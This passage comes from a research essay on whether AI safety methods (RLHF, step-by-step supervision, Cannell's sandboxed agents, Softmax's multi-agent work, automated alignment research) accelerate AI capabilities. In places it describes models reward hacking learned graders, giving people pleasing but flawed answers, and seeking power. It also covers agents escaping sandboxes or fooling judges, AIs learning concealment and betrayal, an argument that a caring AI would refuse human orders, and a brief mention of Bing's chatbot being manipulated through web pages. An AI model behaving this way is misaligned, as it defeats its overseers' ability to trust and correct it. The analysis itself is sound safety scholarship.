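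But Christiano also concedes that the next step wasn't ready to start. He had expected debate and similar methods to work on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and meanwhile worked on something suited to small models, which he calls the most compelling argument against the work's impact. In terms of Soares's model of safety research, RLHF was finished early, but the next step had to wait for bigger models, so much of the time it saved was lost.

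In a footnote he added later, Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He calls this a wild guess and says there is room for debate either way. He puts himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10.

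### Was ChatGPT worth $10 billion?

Habryka thought the effect was far larger. Writing soon after the launch of ChatGPT, he estimated that it was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. He also doubted that others would have done the same soon. By his account a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other capabilities lab had set up an RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, whose staff came in large part from OpenAI. (The gap was in fact almost two and a half years, which helps his case.)

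Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that the interface and the release mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary people and let anyone try it, instead of offering it to developers. ChatGPT went viral because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In his view, a model trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and the public would have realized how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He allowed that releasing ChatGPT might have been a very destructive decision, but he saw that as a criticism of the release rather than of RLHF.

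Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it first appeared. Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside Google and Microsoft, and put the 2023 total at $200 to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of that, which Christiano was willing to accept. They still disagreed about what effect the money had.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
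| Effect of ChatGPT on total AI investment | about $10 billion | probably agrees (2–5%) |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Part of ChatGPT's effect that is due to RLHF | at least half | small |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thinks this money was aimed more directly at general AI than most AI spending, and so counts for three to five times as much. Halving his range gives 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF itself. All these numbers are guesses, as both men acknowledge.

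The top of Habryka's range, 16 weeks, is about 0.3 years, which matches the acceleration in the toy calculation's row where the project goes as planned. By his timing figures, RLHF was worth doing if it shortened the longest chain of safety research by more than that. Christiano's concession about debate makes it doubtful that RLHF did. Time may also be the wrong measure, since Habryka worries more about the number of companies that joined the race. He expected regulation to be harder in a world where Google and Microsoft were both committed to general AI. Another commenter expected the opposite, because large companies often lobby for rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

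### What would separate the two views

The core disagreement is about what would happen if one copy of a model were trained only on good written dialogues and another with RLHF. Somebody could test this by offering both on the same free chat page and seeing which one people return to and which one gives answers that embarrass the company.

Ouyang and colleagues compared the full InstructGPT model with a version of the same size that had only imitated the labelers' written answers, and labelers preferred the full model 73% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works "nearly as well", at least on those prompts with that data. But the raters were paid contractors, and nobody knows whether a preference of that size would determine a product's popularity.

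The commenters under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* looked for evidence in two later OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with RL against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. A commenter who had tested the older model found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. Both observations are weak evidence because OpenAI may have changed the training data at the same time. A bigger problem is that the older model already depended on human ratings, so the comparison can show the effect of adding RL but not the effect of adding human feedback.

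Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the best substitute for RLHF had produced a chatbot that Habryka considered economically unviable. Others answered that Microsoft had probably done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, and users could manipulate it through the web pages it searched.

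One commenter guessed that RLHF only modestly improves a model's good answers but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. That would explain most of this, since benchmarks would show little improvement, as Christiano observed, but a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot would care a great deal, as Habryka claimed.

Habryka said he would be moved on whether somebody else would have done it by RLHF teams in organisations with no connection to Christiano's. Some evidence supports Christiano. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier research that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation, and academics had been publishing on RL from preferences for years before 2017. The idea was in circulation, but nobody can point to an unconnected company that was about to put it into a product. After ChatGPT, everyone had a reason to copy it, so we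 can no longer observe what they would have done on their own.

### Rewarding each step

Suppose a model has to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The right equation is $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$, which gives $x = 14$. If the model writes $3x+7$ by mistake, it gets $x = -14$. If it then drops the minus sign, it gets the correct answer. Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so it gives this solution full marks, while process supervision marks the step with $3x+7$ as wrong.

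The fraction problem comes from the labelling tool that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used to compare the two kinds of supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They also had a safety reason for supervising steps. A model that learns only from outcomes may learn to exploit whatever check its trainers use, and in the worst case become misaligned in the process. Rewarding the steps directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people have endorsed, which should also be easier to follow.

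"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct, using hired workers' labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give 0.82, and if one of them drops to 50%, the score falls to 0.42. For each test problem, GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

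This solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent for the model to have seen, the process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome-supervised one and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The comparison between these large reward models is not quite fair, because they had different training data. In a smaller experiment with matched data, where the large process-supervised model provided the labels instead of humans, process supervision still did clearly better. An earlier study had found no difference in final answers on grade-school mathematics, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to its having used less feedback.

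"Let's Verify Step by Step" describes its result as a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method, step-by-step supervision, also performed better. The researchers hoped this would encourage others to adopt the method, and they released their whole dataset. They said it was unknown whether the result would hold outside mathematics. They deliberately did not use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions, but called doing so "a natural next step".

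Others adopted process supervision, though not always for safety reasons. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 survey of ways to enhance finished models, lists it as one such method, with a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision. Because human labels were expensive, researchers looked for a way to do without them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) names four projects that generate step labels automatically by Monte Carlo estimation. The usual method is to stop a solution after a given step, let a model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75.

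This method is ingenious, but it defines a good step as one that tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would endorse it. It keeps the detailed feedback that helps with mathematics but replaces the human judgement that was supposed to make the approach safer. This is a fairly clear example of other developers using only the part of a safety method that improves capabilities, which in this case took about a year.

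### What DeepSeek found

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without step-by-step rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without written demonstrations or human preferences. Its only rewards came from a program that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the right markers.

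The RL algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a simplified version of the PPO algorithm behind InstructGPT. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO doesn't need the second large network that PPO uses to estimate how well an answer is going.

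During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although the researchers did not directly reward either behavior. They had left its reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model. The argument for process supervision was almost the opposite, that a model should stay close to reasoning that people endorse.

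R1-Zero had roughly the drawbacks that an advocate of process supervision would predict. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1 model, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and found that it slightly lowered performance. This small loss is also an alignment tax, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

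The team had tried process rewards early on and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists the reasons. Outside tidy mathematics problems, it's hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. If a model does the judging, the learner finds ways to earn reward without reasoning well (reward hacking), so the judge needs repeated retraining. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning altogether, including those that judge only final answers.

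Process rewards may still work in RL despite one team's early failure. Lightman's team used theirs to choose among finished solutions, which gives far less opportunity to exploit a reward model's weaknesses than thousands of training updates do. Guo and colleagues also say that they have no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so better supervision may still be useful where no program can check the answer.

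Guo and colleagues brought preference rewards back in R1's last RL stage, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them made reward hacking more likely. The comparisons behind the helpfulness reward came from another DeepSeek model, not from people. Over that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model's answers please a judge, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, suggests that preference rewards were feasible then only because the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid.

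### Do reasoning models descend from safety work?

R1 shows fairly clearly that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without process supervision. RLHF is more complicated because it combines a reward learned from people with the machinery for running RL on a language model, and R1-Zero used only the machinery. According to Christiano's post, OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, finished in 2019, had to build a good deal of that machinery. Guo and colleagues cite InstructGPT for the standard practice of fine-tuning followed by RL.

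This is the pattern we would expect if the argument about new learners is right. Safety researchers helped get a training loop working with a reward meant to capture human preferences, and less than three years after InstructGPT, another developer ran a version of the loop that rewarded only correct answers. Once a strong reasoning model exists, others don't have to repeat the RL. DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate 800,000 of R1's samples, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, against 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly with large-scale RL.

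This doesn't show that RLHF made reasoning models arrive much earlier. PPO came from general RL research, and checking an answer against a key requires no insight from alignment research. The main thing missing seems to have been a good enough base model. Guo and colleagues credit the potential already present in pretrained models, together with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. Lambert likewise says RL for reasoning became viable with the leading models of about 2024. By then, RL on language models had been possible for five years, so if safety researchers had never worked on it, others would have had a long time to develop it before the base models were ready.

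This could still understate RLHF's effect in two ways. If Habryka is right about ChatGPT, the money it attracted helped pay for those better base models, so RLHF contributed indirectly to reasoning models. RLHF may also have affected R1-Zero more directly, through its pretraining data. That data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the DeepSeek researchers acknowledge that their base model may have picked up abilities from them.

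R1 also was not the first model of its kind. OpenAI had already released o1, so DeepSeek's researchers could see that training a model to reason at length worked before they knew how to do it. It is unclear whether process supervision played a part in o1. The obvious possible link is the step that Lightman's team had called natural in 2023, applying RL to the model that writes the solutions. R1 shows that reasoning models could have arisen without step-by-step supervision, but we can't tell whether o1 did because OpenAI has not published its training recipe.

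## Strategies that need agents nobody has built yet

RLHF and process supervision worked on language models that companies already had. Other strategies try to develop good values in RL agents that start out knowing nothing, roughly as children learn values by growing up among other people. These strategies depend most heavily on new capabilities, because no existing learner can reach human-level competence this way. Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) describes one such plan in detail. Softmax, a laboratory that Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded, is working on another.

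### From selfish to altruistic

Cannell expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability at most things, to resemble a brain. He argues that evolution found an efficient general design for learning, and that engineers who want efficiency will end up with something similar. He also wants to copy how the brain produces empathy, and to test the resulting agents in simulated worlds before anyone trains such an agent on real-world data.

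The agent starts out selfish. The world gives a beginner very little useful reward, so the agent needs a drive that makes it learn anyway. Cannell chooses empowerment, which is roughly an agent's power to affect its own future. The usual definition is the mutual information between the agent's actions $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows, given its present state $s$:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

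Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and the agent picks the mix of actions $p(a)$ that maximizes it. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can choose between. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. In the middle of a room it can reach four squares, which is 2 bits. In a corner it can reach two squares or stay put, which is about 1.6 bits. A dead agent has one possible outcome, which is 0 bits. An agent with this drive will therefore avoid corners and death, although nobody rewarded it for either.

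Empowerment is a good starting drive but a dangerous final one, because knowledge, wealth and allies help with almost any long-term goal. Cannell says agents with no other drive would pile up resources and power endlessly, so an agent's goals have to change as it develops.

The agent lives among others that compete and cooperate with it, and it has to work out their goals to predict what they will do. Cannell thinks an intelligent agent will learn other people's values this way as a by-product. The difficulty is getting it to care about them. The part of the network that represents what somebody else wants doesn't exist when training begins and could form anywhere among billions of neurons, so a designer can't connect it to the agent's goals in advance.

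His solution comes from the brain. Babies, he says, are born with a crude face detector, little more than a template for a smiley face. Better face-recognition circuits develop later and are active at about the same times as the crude detector, so the brain can use the match in timing to find and connect them. He calls this correlation-guided proxy matching and suspects that empathy develops in a similar way. AI developers could take a shortcut by training some early agents, using debugging tools to find the circuits that represent other agents' values, and building a trimmed copy into the next agents as the crude detector.

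The last change is to hand control to these learned values. Cannell gives no formula, but a simple version would be

$$U_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,E_{\text{self}} + \alpha_t \sum_j w_j\,\hat{V}_j$$

Here $E_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own empowerment, $\hat{V}_j$ is its estimate of how well things are going by agent $j$'s values, and $w_j$ is the weight that agent $j$ gets. $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the agent's childhood. If it rises too early, the agent hasn't learned enough to help anyone much, and if it rises too late, the agent is already powerful and still selfish. Cannell considers this timing the central difficulty of the plan.

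He also proposes replacing $\hat{V}_j$ with agent $j$'s empowerment, which is an easier target because the agent then needs to know only how to keep others' options open. In Cannell's view, a 2021 paper by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques showed that this works in simple environments. But their agents had no complex learned model of the world, so the problem of finding the right circuits did not arise.

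### Growing up in a world without computers

The agents learn in a simulation sandbox, which Cannell calls a simbox. The first could be a text adventure with a language model as game master, later ones might resemble Minecraft, and the last would be as rich as the real world. Most would have a historical or fantasy setting in which magic stands in for technology. Magic gives the agents something difficult to master and lets the designers include an equivalent of nuclear weapons.

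The agents don't know that there is an outside world, or even what a computer is. This makes escape less likely, but its main purpose is to make the tests reliable, since agents can't try to impress judges they have never heard of. The judges' scores are also never used to reward the agents, so training can't teach the agents to fool the judges. The judges can read the agents' thoughts.

A good deal of the proposal is about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour has a selfish reason to behave well, which spoils the test. Cannell observes that human societies have repeatedly invented divine judgement, so the designers would have to write belief systems without it. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism and the Greek philosophers.

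The tests put the agent's interests in conflict with those of others, and panels of people score what it does. In the final test, an agent that has won control of its world can either keep that power for good and leave the other agents dead, or die itself to bring them all back to life and give them lasting power. The judges could also revive the losers from several worlds and ask which winner's world they would rather live in.

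Developers would run many such worlds and compare how designs score on intelligence and altruism as the agents get more capable. Most individual agents would never leave, since the aim is to choose a design. Developers would then train the best design afresh outside the sandbox. Cannell estimates that this process adds about one training run. A developer who needed 20 runs anyway would do 20 in the sandbox and one outside, which is 5% more.

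| Step | Does it need a more capable learner? |
|---|---|
| Writing the worlds, belief systems and altruism tests | No. People can do this with existing language models |
| Giving simple agents a drive to empower others | No. Small environments are enough |
| Learning detailed models of other minds from experience | Yes |
| Finding those models in the network and connecting them to the agent's goals | Partly. Researchers can practise on small networks, but the circuits that matter form only in a capable learner |
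| Testing human-level agents | Yes |
| Training the chosen design on real-world data | Yes, and the result is a powerful agent outside the sandbox |

### Why existing language models are not enough

Sandbox tests are informative only if the agent doesn't know about computers, simulations or AI safety tests. A language model can easily play a villager in a fantasy story, but it doesn't meet this condition because it has read about all three. The tests need an agent that becomes intelligent through its experience inside the sandbox.

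Cannell estimates that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 5,000 years of human experience. He would run many copies of an agent in parallel worlds and pool what they learn, so with 100 copies, each would in principle need only 50 years. He acknowledges that a medieval village would still be a much poorer source of knowledge than the internet, and points out that a genius born in a village around 400 BCE would most likely have become a farmer.

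Cannell also had a technical reason to expect a new kind of network. In 2022, the graphics chips (GPUs) that run neural networks could do about 1,000 calculations in the time they took to fetch one byte from memory. Transformers, the networks behind language models, get around this in training by processing roughly 1,000 steps of a text at once. But this means the network can't quickly feed the results of its own thinking back into itself. For a brain that runs at 100 steps a second, the equivalent delay would be 10 seconds. He thought letting a transformer write notes and read them back would help, but probably not enough to reach AGI.

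Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 do something very close to that, and they are far more capable than his remark suggested. His case for a new architecture is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, but the case for a new learner mostly still holds, because reasoning models also start from internet text.

The proposal's descriptions of worlds and tests hardly advance the frontier. But in a footnote, Cannell says he believes he has "cracked this little problem" of running large brain-like networks on GPUs, and hopes to finish the implementation. He gives no details, so there is little reason to assume that it works. If it did, it would be useful to every AI developer at once, and it would be ready long before any method for making agents altruistic.

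He would presumably say in his defence that ideas for artificial brains are easy to come by and hardware is the real limit. He writes that better algorithms can give the best teams a lead of years, but never decades. This is a version of the crowd objection, and it is reassuring only if a few years don't matter. In the toy calculation, two years of acceleration were enough to make a useful project harmful.

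### Softmax and organic alignment

Shear co-founded the streaming company Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. His laboratory, Softmax, aims to understand how individuals come to share goals. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines organic alignment as what happens when interdependent individuals adopt their group's flourishing as a shared goal. The main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but both serve the organism.

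Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Shear adds that organic alignment is never finished. A family stays together because its members keep adjusting to each other, and he wants AI that can keep learning how to be a good member of something larger than itself.

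The experiments use multi-agent RL, in which many agents learn in the same world by earning points in games where they have to cooperate, compete and guess what the others are trying to do. Shear compares the plan with the history of language models. Researchers had little success when they trained a model directly for one task, such as writing emails, and did much better when they trained it on all kinds of text first and specialised it afterwards. He wants to do the same with social life, training agents on every kind of team, rivalry and rule change before fine-tuning them for a particular situation.

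This is harder than ordinary RL because the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing, whereas the thermostat's room obeys the same physics in every round. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor and both step to the same side. Each learns from the collision to step to the other side next time, so they collide again.

Softmax concludes that success requires a very general learning process, "something as powerful as evolution or culture". Taken literally, this is a learner that no laboratory has, and a laboratory that had one would have the most powerful training method in the world. The rest of the plan fits this literal reading better than a milder one, in which the process has to be open-ended like evolution but not as powerful. Once small groups of agents have learned to align, each group is supposed to act as a larger and more capable agent. Those agents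 then learn to align with each other, and the cycle repeats until they can join groups with humans. Softmax calls this "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way", but doesn't say at what level of capability the cycle would stop.

If the plan is acceptable, it is because alignment comes before capability at each level. But alignment and capability are hard to tell apart here. An agent that reads other agents' intentions well is a better teammate, but also a better negotiator and liar. Steiner calls this inherent dual use. Cannell's network architecture is a different case, because others could adopt it without the rest of his plan.

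Shear also says that developers have tuned their training methods to orderly tasks such as mathematics and code, and that the resulting models cope badly around many unpredictable agents. The project would have to fix this weakness, and anyone selling AI agents for ordinary workplaces would want the fix too.

### What Softmax has produced

Softmax's early experiments were far from the frontier. According to TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), a summary of a June 2025 interview, the company ran small, classic RL agents in large simulations and did not use language models. Shear wanted to discover the principles of alignment before scaling up, and compared the company to a drug developer that has nothing to sell until it discovers something.

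Much of the code is public. GitHub's *Metta AI* describes an open-source project on how cooperation emerges among AI agents, and PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists six packages from Softmax. The central one is a simulator. According to PyPI's *MettaGrid Environment*, its agents operate on a grid, need energy for every action, and can gather resources, share them or fight. Other developers can use this code, but a fast simulator for small agents adds only modestly to what they already have.

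Softmax has also built a test of teamwork, which it describes in *The Alignment League Benchmark*. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid and defend it against a swarm of machines. They can communicate only through movement and emoji, and each team gets one score. The organisers shuffle agents between teams to see which ones improve a team. If teams with a certain agent average 60 points and comparable teams without it average 50, the agent adds about 10 points to a team's score.

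This is a sensible way to find good teammates, but it is weak evidence that an agent has good values. An agent that is simply better at gathering resources will also raise its team's score, and even a completely selfish agent has reason to cooperate because the score is shared. Cannell's final test is better in this respect, since an agent that makes the altruistic choice dies.

Softmax has published few results. In late 2026, its *Essays and research* listed essays and a reading list but no technical paper, although its *Media* includes a technical talk from July 2025. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge whether the agents have learned to align in small groups, which was the plan's first goal.

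*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) is the essay closest to the research. It starts from a poll that spread on Twitter, in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Agarwal reports that language models often pick blue when they answer quickly and red when they reason at length, because red is safe whatever the others do. As Agarwal says, the results are suggestive at best, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

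Agarwal proposes a remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution, in which agents would practise bargaining, repairing trust and keeping promises in environments where their behaviour has consequences. Agarwal argues by analogy that models learned some programming from reading code but became much better once RL rewarded them for code that worked, so perhaps they also need practice to become good at cooperating. The essay reports no training results. The analogy also suggests that the capability gain could be large if the idea worked.

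By late 2026 the emphasis had shifted from small agents to coding agents that other companies make. On its home page, Softmax invited people to work with an agent such as Claude or Codex to write players for multiplayer game leagues. Participants can improve the agent's prompts, tools or memory, or train their own model with RL. The games Softmax listed in August included a four-player farming game and an adaptation of World of Warcraft. Softmax criticizes today's AIs on the page for training on static, single-player problems, though one of its leagues is *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which a single agent pushes four crates around a walled room.

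This work could still affect the frontier without producing a new learner. The leagues are RL environments with quick, checkable rewards, a kind laboratories already buy from other vendors. Softmax promises that cooperation and negotiation skills from the games will carry over to the real world. If they do, training in the leagues would make current agents more capable. The effect is probably small because laboratories already have many environments, but it would be larger if social environments are as scarce as Softmax believes.

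### Leaving the sandbox

A design that behaves well in the sandbox may behave differently outside it. Cannell's tests depend on the agent's ignorance, but a useful agent has to know about the real world. The version that developers release will have learned about computers, AI and probably the tests themselves, so it will act in the conditions that the tests excluded.

Cannell says proxy matching goes wrong when a young animal's surroundings differ too much from those its ancestors knew. For example, a gosling that hatches in front of a person may imprint on the person as if they were its mother. A crude detector for other agents' values that works among villagers and wizards might likewise identify the wrong thing when the agent is trained on real-world data.

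Cannell plans for some of this. He wants many tests at increasing levels of complexity, so that developers can work out how altruism changes with scale and predict what will happen outside the sandbox. He also argues that a world's exact physics doesn't matter much, because intelligent agents learn whatever physics their world has, and he notes that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation. But engineers trust those simulations because they have compared them with real crashes and explosions, and the sandbox is supposed to avoid testing a powerful new agent in the real world.

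### Running the agents without the safeguards

Nothing prevents people from training the same learner outside the sandbox. Cannell himself says that a design can be safe in the sandbox and completely unsafe if somebody scales it up and trains it on the internet. The extra 5% in the earlier example understates the cost of safety because it leaves out the money the sandboxed runs could have earned outside. An agent that has never heard of a computer can't write software, whereas a competitor who skips the sandbox has a product after the first successful run.

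A competitor could also copy only the selfish part of Cannell's design, which is the part others would most want, and leave out the later change of goals that makes the agent altruistic. In this respect the design is worse than a neutral learning algorithm. Its agent learns in order to gain power over its future, so without the change of goals it would be a capable agent that seeks power for itself.

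Cannell answers that brain-like AGI is coming anyway, most likely within the decade, and that developers will use an alignment method if it reduces capability only slightly. It is plausible that they would make agents altruistic towards paying customers, but less plausible that they would do the slow, careful testing needed to show whether an agent still cares about people once it no longer needs them.

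### Caring about each other but not about people

Agents can cooperate well with each other and still treat everyone else badly. Agarwal concedes this, listing cancer, slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war among the failures of cooperating life. Factory farming is perhaps the closest parallel, since people cooperate well to run it and the animals have no say. Agarwal also admits that AIs might learn betrayal and concealment faster in a world with many of them.

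Softmax defines organic alignment as something that arises among individuals who need each other. The agents in a simulation need each other because the designers made the game that way. Advanced AI may not need people for very long, even though people will need it. Softmax plans to add human participants to its benchmark, and the leagues already bring people and agents together. This should help AI systems learn how to work with humans, but it gives them no lasting reason to do so. Shear hopes for agents that actually care, as a well-raised child does, but so far the games reward agents for scoring points.

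Cannell's agents have an advantage here, because they are supposed to help any agent they recognise, including humans. But maximising a person's empowerment may not help them. Somebody who gives away their savings or retires early has fewer options afterwards, so an AI that maximised that person's empowerment would try to stop them. Cannell accepts empowerment as an approximation, on the grounds that people with more power to act can pursue whatever they turn out to want. Only the later, more dangerous tests could show whether the approximation stays close enough when a very capable agent optimises it.

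### Whether anybody needs such agents

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, disputes the premise in his conversation with Shear on The Cognitive Revolution. He argues that even AGI can remain a tool, an extension of what people want to do, and that treating it as a separate being we have to live alongside is a kind of category error. If he is right, we don't need to grow an agent with its own values, or to build the learner that would make one possible.

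Shear replies that a superhuman tool is dangerous whether or not people can control it. If they can't, it does something nobody asked for. If they can, it carries out the wishes of people who are no wiser than before, which he compares to handing out atomic bombs. He argues that a being that cares about others would refuse a terrible order. He also asks what evidence would convince Krier that an AI was a being, and Krier has no clear answer ready.

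But Shear grants that a very powerful tool without feelings is possible, and he wants developers to keep building limited tools that people can steer. He expects more general intelligences to be beings, but his warning also applies if they remain tools. Developers can also train a tool to refuse some orders, but Shear sees that as just another rule, which fails when whoever wrote it was wrong. Like Shear, Krier doesn't want anyone to settle the right values permanently. He would leave that to something like liberal democracy, where people with different values argue and adjust, an approach that needs no new kind of learner.

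## Building AI researchers to solve alignment

Large AI laboratories depend on future capabilities in a different way. They plan to train AI systems to do alignment research and then hand much of the problem over to them. These systems would be language models with further training, so the plan doesn't require raising an agent in a sandbox. But the models would have to be good enough at research to make progress where people are stuck, and such models would probably be good at capability research too.

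### OpenAI's 2022 plan

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the best-known version of this strategy in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI would first train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. People would spend less and less time doing research and more time reviewing it, while the AI systems helped align their successors.

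This is a smaller goal than solving alignment outright. Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the aim was only to align a system that could make more alignment progress than people can. He and his co-authors expected such a system to need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general-purpose AI or one much smarter than people. They thought language models were well suited to the work because their training data includes a lot about human values and the models don't pursue goals of their own without further training. Much alignment research consists of text and code, so the models would not need unrestricted internet access.

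OpenAI didn't have a model that could do alignment research in 2022. Leike and his co-authors wrote that future versions of InstructGPT, the programming model Codex and the web-browsing model WebGPT could be a foundation for one, but that the existing versions weren't capable enough yet. Their plan therefore relied on further capability progress, although they didn't argue for speeding it up.

They also admitted that the least capable model that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous if it isn't aligned. In that case, people would have to solve much of the problem before they could get any help with it. Nothing restricts such a model to alignment research, so its owner has to choose to use it that way while competitors use theirs to build stronger AI. If the model doubles the speed of alignment research and a slightly stronger one might make it ten times faster, the owner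 can also cite alignment as a reason to train the stronger one.

### Recursive reward modelling

RLHF assumes that people can tell good work from bad. That becomes harder as the work becomes more difficult, and a model may then learn to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's main answer was recursive reward modelling, in which earlier models help people judge later ones. With book summaries, for example, it could work like this:

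1. Developers use ordinary RLHF to train a model to summarise single chapters, which people can judge by reading the chapter.
2. A second model summarises whole books. Reading each book would take too long, so people use the first model's chapter summaries to decide which book summary is better.
3. A new reward model learns from these assisted comparisons, and RL trains the second model against it.
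4. The second model then helps people judge something harder, such as a report that draws on hundreds of books, and the cycle repeats.

By 2022, OpenAI had trained a book summariser and used its chapter summaries to help people evaluate it. OpenAI had also trained a model to criticise its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. This held even when other people had deliberately written summaries that looked plausible but were wrong.

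That is a useful improvement, but it doesn't measure how many flaws remain. Suppose a summary has 10 flaws and a reviewer finds 4 alone and 6 with AI help. RL will discourage the kinds of flaw that reviewers catch and do nothing about the rest. If the resulting model becomes the next assistant, it may not point out flaws that nobody trained it to avoid. OpenAI listed this as a limitation, since AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

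Recursive reward modelling would also be valuable to developers with no interest in alignment. If it let people judge difficult work accurately, it would provide a reward for tasks that no program can check. That would be a new RL capability, which others could use to train AI systems to be better lawyers, analysts or AI researchers.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) doubt that human feedback can train AI to do the parts of alignment research that are hardest to check, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. Human approval doesn't show that such a judgement is correct, and the AI has to get it right the first time. They expect automated research to contain more undetected systematic errors than human research.

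They add that the overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every study is sound, because whoever combines the studies may misjudge how their uncertainties are related. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the same AI wrote all three and has one blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10%.

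### Bringing forward the skills that safety research needs

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss when to defer to AIs, which means letting them do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handling outside risks and making strategic decisions. They consider deferring in a hurry hugely risky and would much rather gain more time, but they think it may be the best option left if nobody can.

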